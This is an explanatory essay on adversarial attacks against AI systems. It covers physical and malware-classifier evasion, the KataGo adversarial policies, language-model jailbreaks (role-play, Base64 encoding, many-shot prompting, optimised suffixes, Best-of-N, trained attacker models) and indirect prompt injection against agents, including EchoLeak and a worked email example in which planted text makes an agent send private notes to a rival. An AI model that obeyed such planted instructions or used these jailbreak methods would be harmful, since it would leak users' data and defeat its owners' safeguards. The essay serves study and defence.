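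A real car also has to find the sign in the scene before reading it, using a program called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues, who had shared their data for that paper, later reported that an improved version of the attack did fool a detector called YOLO. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) notes a more practical difficulty, which is that the attacker has to alter every sign. It presents a dotted sticker for the camera instead, but the attacker then needs physical access to the camera.

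### A malware detector and a video game

In 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber got past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus program that businesses were using. The program used a neural network to class files as malicious or harmless. SC Media reported that Skylight analysed the program and found it biased towards the code of a popular video game. Cylance's programmers had apparently whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false positives.

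Skylight copied strings of text from the game's main program and added them to the end of malicious files. The detector then missed all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019. According to SC Media's *Cylance Protect AV vulnerability patched*, the reported success rate was about 85%, and the disguised files included well-known malware families such as Zeus and Dridex.

This closely resembled the good word attack on spam filters. The attacker left the harmful part of the file unchanged and added material that the model associated with harmless files. Skylight needed no gradients at run time, but it knew more than a black-box attacker would, because it had studied the product's engine and model. Owners who install a detector on their customers' computers make such study easier.

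On 1 August, the CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University group that publishes notices about software flaws, issued *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). It warned that versions of Cylance's antivirus products from before 21 July would probably mistake specially crafted malicious files for harmless ones. The next day CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), which directed users to the CERT notice.

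Cylance, by then part of BlackBerry, disputed that the bypass was "universal". In a statement published in CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Affected* (2019), it wrote that it had learned of the flaw on 18 July, fixed it fully and sent the update to customers automatically. According to Dark Reading's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Cylance added checks for tampering, trained the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The same article called Skylight irresponsible for disclosing the flaw without going through Cylance.

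These changes are better than a simple blocklist because they address the cause of the bypass, not just the strings from one game. But "fully fixed" is the vendor's own verdict, and customers can't tell from it how the new version would do against an attacker who knew about the changes. According to SecurityWeek, Skylight said it had picked Cylance for practical reasons and believed other AI-based products were vulnerable too.

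### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

Go is a good test of whether more capable models are harder to fool, because the best Go programs are far stronger than any person and train by playing against an opponent.

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches ahead, with the amount of search measured in "visits" per move. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

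In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but not its weights. It started with random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first an early, weak version and then stronger ones. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's next move. This training rewarded anything that worked against KataGo, unlike self-play, which would have rewarded good Go in general.

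The first adversary exploited a scoring loophole by getting KataGo to pass early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

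The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a much deeper weakness. After KataGo built a large ring of stones, the adversary surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The original KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

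The adversary played Go so poorly that amateurs could defeat it. It beat KataGo only by steering it into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. It also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

People transferred the attack more successfully. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

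### Three attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version searching at only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from how convolutional networks process the board. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

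| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks it into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such positions in training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with few stones inside | 65,536 | 42% |
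| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, from an adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Attacks also generally needed more computing than before, though this adversary still used less than 5% as much as the program it beat. Each defended program learned to handle the rings it had encountered but still misjudged others that a person would find no harder.

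Defending against any one known attack took little computing, but finding new attacks to train on took much more. In the nine-round experiment, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defence might succeed if researchers could find varied attacks with less computing. Convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause of the weakness, because the vision transformer failed too. The researchers now suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never see the positions that expose its mistakes.

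The results show that a program can be superhuman on average and still fail badly in the worst case. Playing strength measures how well KataGo does in the positions that strong opponents normally create, but an attacker can create other ones. Extra search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the flaw.

It is less certain how far this extends beyond Go. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue, by contrast, that Go should be one of the easiest places to achieve robustness, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and a program can resist attack without playing worse. They are probably right about the rules, but all the programs tested learned in much the same way, so a shared gap in training may explain all the failures.

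### Do laboratory attacks matter in practice?

None of these cases shows a criminal causing harm, so a sceptic could accept all the results and still doubt that criminals will use them. The spectacles and stickers worked best when their designers knew the model's weights. Training the ring adversary took 2,223 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or about six years, though many processors can share the work. Security researchers produced both the Cylance bypass and its entry in a public database of AI flaws, AVID (2023).

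Attackers often have easier options, too. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down, which would also make human drivers miss it. A sticker calculated to fool the model makes sense only for an attacker who wants people to see nothing wrong.

The argument is much weaker for spam and malware. Spammers padded their messages with innocent words and hid text in images because they made money from every message that got through. Malware authors have the same motive, and they can test a file privately on a copy of the detector before releasing it. Neither group needs to calculate a gradient. Skylight's method was crude, yet it worked on most of the files tested.

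A lack of reported incidents also doesn't prove that a system is safe. A detector raises no alarm for a malicious file it classes as harmless, so its owner may never learn of a successful evasion. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness before they trained a program to look for one. That search took a lot of computation, but it only had to be done once. After they published the ring attack, other players used it by hand against several of the top Go programs, including some whose code was never public.

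## How do jailbreaks get language models to do what they were trained to refuse?

KataGo lost games in positions that its training had not prepared it for. Jailbreaks often exploit the same kind of gap in a language model. KataGo only had to win, but a chatbot's owner trains it both to be helpful and to refuse some requests, and jailbreaks also exploit the conflict between these two goals.

### Two causes

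Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in training. The first, "competing objectives", arises because training rewards a chatbot for producing likely text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the other two aims. The second, "mismatched generalization", arises because a model learns language from a huge and varied collection of text, but its owner uses far fewer examples to train it to refuse. The model can therefore follow many kinds of request that it never learned to refuse.

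Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels and trains it never to name the murderer. A reader can exploit competing objectives by telling it to begin its answer with "Of course, it was". The chatbot normally follows harmless instructions about wording, and sentences that start that way seldom turn into refusals. A reader can exploit mismatched generalization by asking the question in Morse code, if the model learned Morse code from the web but its refusal training used only plain English.

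Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 forbidden requests from the model owners' own red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses). They labelled the models' answers by hand.

| Technique | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None, request sent as it is | 3% | 0% |
| Telling the model to open with agreement | 22% | 0% |
| Ruling out the usual wording of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
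| Encoding request and answer in Base64, which turns text into a run of letters and digits | 34% | 38% |
| AIM, a popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| A combination of several techniques | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 techniques works | 100% | 100% |

Two control tests support the explanation. When Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to open with "Hello!" instead of agreement, the success rate fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the rules about refusals, telling the model to consider apologising, the rate fell from 25% to zero. The wording therefore mattered, not just the presence of extra text in the prompt. But the researchers could confirm the causes only indirectly, because the models' owners kept their training data private.

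The success rates are out of date, but researchers still use the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization by combining techniques that a model can resist one at a time.

### Role-play, persuasion and gradual escalation

Role-play relies mainly on competing objectives. A reader might ask the publisher's chatbot for a scene in which the detective explains the case to her sister. Naming the murderer would help the chatbot write a good scene and stay in character.

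Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. It also refused a harmless request placed in the same role-play, a false positive. Other techniques still worked on all 32 requests, so blocking one family of jailbreaks did little to stop an attacker who could switch to another.

Persuasion gives the model a reason to comply, such as a reader's claim to be a novel's editor. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Lennart Meincke and colleagues took tactics known to influence people and tested them on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and on models from two other leading laboratories. Meincke's summary was that "People can jailbreak or bypass protections with basic persuasion techniques".

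Gradual escalation spreads the request over a conversation. The reader asks who the suspects are, then where each of them was that evening, then whose story doesn't hold up. The reader never directly asks who the murderer is, and each answer becomes part of the text the model continues, which makes the next small step look natural. Microsoft researchers described one such technique, Crescendo, in 2024. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft said Crescendo could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

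### Codes and unfamiliar languages

Encodings rely on mismatched generalization. An encoding helps the attacker only if the model can read the encoded text but its refusal training does not carry over to that text. Besides Base64, Wei and colleagues list ciphers, synonyms for sensitive words, words split into pieces and translation into other languages.

The Base64 results also show that refusal depends on the answer as well as the question. On GPT-4, encoding only the question worked for 9% of requests and encoding only the answer for 6%, but encoding both worked for 34%. A harmful answer that begins in plain English can still trigger a refusal partway through, because the model also processes what it has written so far. Encoding the answer too prevents plain English text in it from triggering that refusal.

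### Hundreds of examples

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, an ability researchers call in-context learning. Given a list of English words with their French translations, a model will usually translate the next English word without being told to.

Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability. The attacker fills the prompt with an invented dialogue in which an assistant answers many questions of the kind it should refuse, then adds the real question at the end. For the publisher's chatbot, the dialogue might contain 200 questions about other novels, each followed by the murderer's name. Prompts this long became possible only when owners increased the amount of text a model can read at once. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), that limit was about the length of a long essay at the start of 2023, and some models could read several long novels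 a year later.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that the attack failed on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. If P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after n examples, their results follow the formula

average of −log P = C · n^(−α) + K.

C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how quickly the examples take effect, and K is a floor that more examples cannot lower. If C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0 (values invented for easy arithmetic), the right-hand side is 4 with 4 examples, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. With 64 examples it is 1, or 37%, and with 256 it is 0.5, or 61%.

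Now suppose the owner's safety training doubles C to 16. The probability after 256 examples drops from 61% to 37%, but 1,024 examples bring it back to 61%. In practice, Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training made a harmful answer less likely at the start but did not reduce α, so an attacker with enough room in the prompt could offset the training by adding examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

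*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) offers a statistical explanation. Safety training gives the model a strong initial bias towards safe answers, and each harmful example in the prompt counts as evidence against it. If the initial odds were a million to one against a harmful answer and each example doubled the odds in its favour, 20 examples would make them about even. Real examples overlap, however, and one that resembles the others adds less evidence. This fits a result from Anil and colleagues, who tried to get deceptive content out of a model. Examples about discrimination alone did not work, but a mixture of every topic except deception worked as well as examples of deception.

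The attack works only through a programming interface, because ordinary chat websites do not let users insert invented assistant replies. Long invented dialogues are also fairly easy to recognise. Anthropic reported that checking and modifying prompts before they reached the model cut the success rate in one case from 61% to 2%.

### Optimised strings

People can understand most role-play prompts. Attackers can also use a computer to search for a suffix, a string of apparently random word fragments that makes a model comply when added to the end of a request.

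Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, set up the search as an optimisation problem. They did not try to specify a whole harmful answer, since a question has many possible answers and the suffix should work for other questions too. They specified only how the answer should begin, with a phrase of agreement that repeats the request, and looked for the suffix s that minimises

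L(s) = −log p(agreeing opening | request + s).

The probability of the opening of the reply is the product of the probabilities of its fragments. If three fragments have probabilities 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8, the opening has a probability of 0.004. Raising the first to 0.5 increases the total to 0.2. Once the model has agreed to the request, it tends to go on to answer it. The opening repeats the request because a suffix could otherwise succeed by getting the model to agree to something else, such as telling a joke.

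This search is harder than the one for altered images. An attacker can brighten a pixel by one level and expect the gradient to predict the effect fairly well. But there is nothing halfway between two text fragments, so the smallest possible change replaces one fragment with another, and the gradient may predict the effect of a change that large badly. The attacker also cannot try every suffix. With a vocabulary of 32,000 fragments, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 fragments, and 640,000 ways to replace just one fragment in any of them.

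Zou and colleagues used the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. At each step, their method

1. picks the 256 most promising replacements for each of the 20 positions,
2. draws 512 of these at random and runs the model on each to measure the actual loss,
3. keeps the replacement with the lowest loss.

After 500 steps, a single suffix for Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, worked on 98% of 100 requests not used in the search. A suffix for Llama 2, another open model, worked on 84%. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that tried replacements at only one position per step, reached 35% on Llama 2.

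In 2023, Zou and colleagues built these suffixes on small open models and found that they transferred surprisingly well to closed commercial ones. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of 388 requests on GPT-3.5, 66% on Google's PaLM 2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher figures for the two GPT models. The suffixes may have worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Searching for too long made transfer worse because the suffix became too closely fitted to the models it was built on.

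Later studies found mixed evidence on how general such strings are. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined over 1,000 suffixes for Google's open model Gemma 2, each built for one request. Most worked on more than 2% of other harmful requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%. The suffixes helped even when the researchers had already written the agreeing opening into the model's answer, so they must do more than force the first few words. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that the search was harder on models with extra training against attacks. It sometimes required suffixes of 100 to 300 fragments and up to 3,000 steps.

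Researchers are still improving the search for jailbreaks. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) runs several short searches instead of one long one, then chooses which results to develop further.

### Asking the same thing thousands of times

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker needs neither gradients nor ingenuity. Their program sends the same request repeatedly with random changes, such as shuffled letters and stray capitals, until the model gives a harmful answer. The publisher's chatbot might refuse "Who killed the colonel?" 60 times in various spellings and answer "wHo kiLled teh cOlonel?" on the next try.

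"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested an attack that sends a model many variations of the same request, using 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of them when asked once in plain text, 41% when sent up to 100 variations of each, and 78% when sent up to 10,000. GPT-4o answered 89% when sent up to 10,000. The attack exploits both the randomness in how models choose words and their sensitivity to small changes in the input. A successful variation worked only about 20% of the time when sent again.

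If all requests had been equally hard and all tries independent, a rate of 41% after 100 tries would have risen above 99% within 1,000. It rose much more slowly because some requests get through quickly while others hold out for thousands of tries. Hughes and colleagues found that the average over all requests roughly follows

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b),

where N is the number of tries. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are enough for a rough extrapolation. The negative logarithm of 0.41 is 0.892, and that of 0.78 is 0.248. A hundred times as many tries therefore divided the left-hand side by 3.6, which gives b ≈ 0.28 and a ≈ 3.2. Another hundredfold increase, to a million tries, would divide 0.248 by 3.6 again and leave 0.069, a success rate of about 93%.

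Hughes and colleagues checked such forecasts over a shorter range by fitting the formula to 1,000 tries and predicting the results at 7,200 or 10,000. The average error was 4.6 percentage points, and the forecasts tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to break. A forecast for a million tries goes ten times further beyond the data, so the 93% is much less certain.

The formula does not suit every model, either. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B does not follow it. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no clean power law at all. In his model, a variation of a request succeeds with probability

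p = e^(−α − η/T),

where α is the request's basic resistance (unrelated to the α for many-shot attacks), η is an extra barrier that differs randomly between variations, and T is the temperature, a setting for how randomly the model chooses its words. Averaged over many requests, this produces a curve that looks like a power law over a short range but gradually steepens. The share of requests that still fail then shrinks faster than a fixed exponent predicts, which would explain why some of the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low. It would also put the success rate at a million tries above 93%.

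Biroli's formula, fitted to at most 100 tries, predicted the results of 10,000 tries. But he tested it on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading commercial models, and he mostly added noise inside the models instead of changing letters. Neither formula accounts for the owner closing the attacker's account.

### Attacks run by other models

Most random changes to a prompt fail, whereas a person would read each refusal and adjust the prompt. A second language model can automate this. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge model scores the answer and passes its comments to the attacker, which uses them to revise the prompt.

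A chatbot with ordinary safety training usually refuses to attack another model. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed the refusals of 22 open models by training them further on nearly 1,500 harmful examples. Refusals seem to be shallow enough that an attacker with the model's files can remove them.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, went further and trained models specifically to attack. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Their attacker holds several separate conversations with the target about the same forbidden goal. A judge scores each reply between 0 and 1, and training compares each score r with the rest of the group:

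advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four replies score 0, 0, 0.2 and 1, the average is 0.3 and the advantages are about −0.7, −0.7, −0.2 and +1.7. Training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the one whose reply scored 1 and less likely to write the others. The method also scores the attacker's prompts to keep the attacker on its goal.

The best attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. With up to five turns per conversation, it succeeded on 90% of requests from one test set and 91% from another against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the target it had trained against. The same model with the same instructions but no training managed about 60%. Against three models it had not trained against, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, it succeeded on 82–93%. Models that had only lost their refusals were willing to attack but much less skilled at it,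 succeeding on 11–55% of requests against GPT-4.1.

These results do not show how hard it would be to break a current flagship model behind several layers of safeguards. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the other three targets are small open models. The researchers put no safety classifier (a separate model that blocks harmful inputs or outputs) between attacker and target, so the experiment tested only the models' own refusals. The attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests, and the researchers' attempts to make it more varied had little effect. A model owner could probably learn to recognise those few, though a new round of training might produce others.

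### Are more capable models harder to jailbreak?

A more capable model can be easier or harder to jailbreak, depending on the attack. Wei and colleagues found that the AIM role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 75% of those to the more capable GPT-4. Encoding the requests in Base64 worked on 34% of them with GPT-4 but only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually could not understand the encoded text. Every new ability gives the model's owner another kind of input to cover in refusal training. Many-shot jailbreaking also tends to work better on larger models, which learn faster from examples.

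Panfilov and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that a model's capability helps it resist jailbreaks. They tested over 600 pairs of attacker and target models with four attacks that imitate human tactics, including Crescendo, and measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable attackers succeeded more often and more capable targets were harder to break, with success falling sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. The researchers concluded that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve, while better open models will put existing systems at greater risk.

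This is a correlation. Newer models tend to be more capable, but their owners have also had more time to train them against known attacks. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their test scores suggest, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. The newest targets in their study date from 2025.

The attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained also weakens the conclusion. Qwen2.5-14B is generally much less capable than GPT-4.1, yet it succeeded on 90% of requests after practising on GPT-4.1. The weak Go player that beat KataGo had also trained against its target. General ability may predict the success of an attacker that improvises, but it seems a poor guide to one that has trained on its target.

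### Are the answers any use to an attacker?

These percentages may not mean much, because a model can stop refusing without saying anything useful. Some early tests did not separate useful answers from useless ones. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) used a rule from Zou and colleagues that counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "illegal". That rule counts nonsense as a success but not a detailed harmful answer that happens to include the word "illegal".

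Wei and colleagues read the answers and recorded a success only if the reply was on topic. They labelled other non-refusals "unclear", which would include a bath bomb recipe given in reply to a question about a real bomb. ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, produced unclear results for 62% of requests to GPT-4 and 91% of requests to Claude v1.3, so it usually avoided a refusal without getting an on-topic answer. The researchers did not grade accuracy, but jailbroken answers often seemed informative and correct to them.

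Hughes and colleagues checked every answer that their automatic judge had flagged and removed the false alarms. They counted partial answers as successes, reasoning that even fragments can help an attacker, but described most of the answers as comprehensive. Bullwinkel and colleagues considered quality during training, rewarding an answer only if it was on topic and either harmful or detailed. However, their final percentages come from a yes-or-no classifier.

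The sceptic is therefore right about some of the early figures, but careful reading still found successful jailbreaks. These checks do not establish whether the instructions would work. A reader can see that an answer is relevant and detailed without knowing whether a step in a laboratory procedure is wrong, and an attacker who needs the model's help may not know either. This matters less for insults or disinformation, where the text itself does the harm and the attacker can judge it by reading it.

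## How can a web page or an email redirect an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a mailbox or a browser, so that it can act as well as answer. A prompt injection reaches the model indirectly, through a web page, an email or a file that somebody else's agent reads, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot types the request and reads the answer themselves.

### One stream of text

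Everything an agent reads goes into the same text as the owner's instructions and the user's request, and only training leads the model to treat the parts differently. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *Composable Trust for Language Models* that nothing in the design of these models separates instructions from data.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the database its command separately from what the user typed, but a language model has no separate channel for data. Software can't check the text against a fixed format either, because, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, ordinary language doesn't have one.

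Suppose Nora keeps a prize-winning marmalade recipe in her notes, and a rival cook wants it.

1. Nora asks her agent to find the date of the village fair in her email and put it in her calendar.
2. The model asks the agent's software to search the mailbox. The software finds an email from the rival, which gives the date and ends with a sentence asking any AI assistant to send the recipe to the sender.
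3. The software adds the whole email to the text the model is working from.
4. The model continues from that text. It has learned to act on requests, and the latest one asks for the recipe, so it tells the software to open Nora's notes and email the recipe to the rival.
5. The software does both, because it can't tell that the request came from the email and not from Nora.
6. The model adds the fair to the calendar and tells Nora that it has done so.

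Nora gets the calendar entry she wanted, so she has no reason to check her sent mail. A well-trained model would often ignore the planted sentence, but the rival can send another email with different wording.

The first full account of this kind of attack was *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper lists other routes for an attack, including pages that a search engine retrieves, emails that an assistant reads, images, and text that users copy from a website and paste into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues found that text on a web page, hidden from the user, could control Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, when it read the page. They also warned of worms, which are emails that make an assistant send the same instructions on to other people. Their worked examples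 showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed.

### Three dangerous conditions

An agent can leak data in this way if it has three things, which Willison (2025) calls "the lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*:

- access to private data, such as Nora's notes,
- exposure to untrusted text, such as the rival's email,
- a way to send data out, such as Nora's mail account.

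Removing any one of them would have kept the recipe safe. The third is the hardest to recognise, because an agent can send data out without sending a message. For example, when an agent loads a picture from a website, it sends the site the picture's address, which can contain stolen text.

The three conditions cover theft but not every kind of harm. An agent that can't send anything out could still delete a file, or mark an urgent email as read so that its user misses a deadline.

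### EchoLeak and later demonstrations

In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents, leak confidential information. The recipient didn't have to click on anything, only to later ask Copilot an ordinary question that led it to retrieve the attacker's email along with internal files. According to Reddy and Gujral, Aim Security reported the flaw, named EchoLeak, privately to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May. Both companies published it on 11 June.

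According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity in its advisory, while the US National Vulnerability Database listed it at 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to extract data from a live product. That seems too strong, since Aim Security was testing the product rather than stealing data, and Willison lists reports of similar flaws going back to ChatGPT in April 2023. He writes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data left. The vendors did not stop the model from following planted instructions.

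Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes several demonstrations from 2026:

- In January the security firm PromptArmor extracted files from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The agent could contact only approved sites, but Anthropic's own site was among them, and the attacker could have an account there.
- In May researchers showed that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send its user an email without asking for approval. Opening the email could leak links to the user's files.
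- In July Ayush Paul got Claude's chat assistant to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through a gap in its rules about which web addresses it could open. Anthropic said it had already found the gap itself, and has since closed it.

In all three cases, the owner had limited what the agent could do on its own, and the researchers found an exception.

Researchers carried out these attacks as demonstrations, which prove that the products had the flaws but don't show how often anyone exploits such flaws for gain. In September 2025 Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way. But victims may not notice a theft. ShadowLeak, a flaw that researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, let a planted email make ChatGPT's research agent send out data from a user's Gmail account. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's computer and company network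 might have shown no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

### How often do attacks succeed?

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test environment that simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Within each setting, it pairs every user task with every attacker goal. The workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals, Slack 21 and 5, travel 20 and 7, and banking 16 and 9, for a total of 629 cases. A program then inspects the mailbox or bank account to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a planted instruction might fool it too.

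In 2024 no model completed more than 66% of the tasks in AgentDojo, even without an attack. Attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best agents, and in 8% when a separate program looked for injections. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones tried to follow the planted instruction but failed. By June 2026 AgentDojo had over 900 combinations of tasks and attackers' goals, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

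The first AgentDojo tests used generic attacks, but human attackers can adapt theirs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran in spring 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated situations. Every model committed every kind of violation tested at least once. Attacks planted in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

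Those rates are per session. Only about 3.4% of individual attempts succeeded, or roughly 62,000 of 1.8 million. The participants also chose how to attack, so the comparison between planted and typed attacks was not a controlled experiment, though the gap is large.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on another Gray Swan competition, which tested only planted instructions. To succeed, an attack usually had to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded even against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 situations. These rates can't be compared with the 27.1% from 2025, because they count attempts instead of sessions and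 the attacks usually had to stay hidden.

Attacks that beat the most resistant model, Opus 4.5, transferred best, succeeding 44–81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, an easier target, worked on Opus 4.5. The participants had one large advantage over a real attacker because they could see the user's conversation with the agent before writing their text, but they could not continue the attack over several turns.

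In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by learning from failures. An attacking model had up to 15 rounds to make a target model break a rule in each of 21 situations. The attacker could see all the earlier replies, while the target started afresh each round. The same three models served as attackers and targets, in a total of 945 battles.

| Target | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
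|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A one-round test would have rated two of these models as perfect. Attackers did better in later rounds because they learned from earlier attempts as well as because they had more tries. In a separate test, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while one that couldn't see them won none with the same number of tries.

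Opus and Gemini also had opposite weaknesses that the averages don't show. In a larger follow-up on a few of the situations, Opus revealed a secret password in 38 of 60 battles, compared with 12 for Gemini. But when the attacker forged a change to a scientific paper's review scores, Gemini accepted it in 47 of 60 battles and Opus in none. The models in this benchmark only wrote out their decisions and had no real tools, so the results may not apply exactly to working agents.

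Defences need the same kind of adaptive testing. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed attacks tailored to each of eight defences. The attacks got past all eight, with success rates above 50%, and attacks in another study that year broke twelve defences.

### What model owners report

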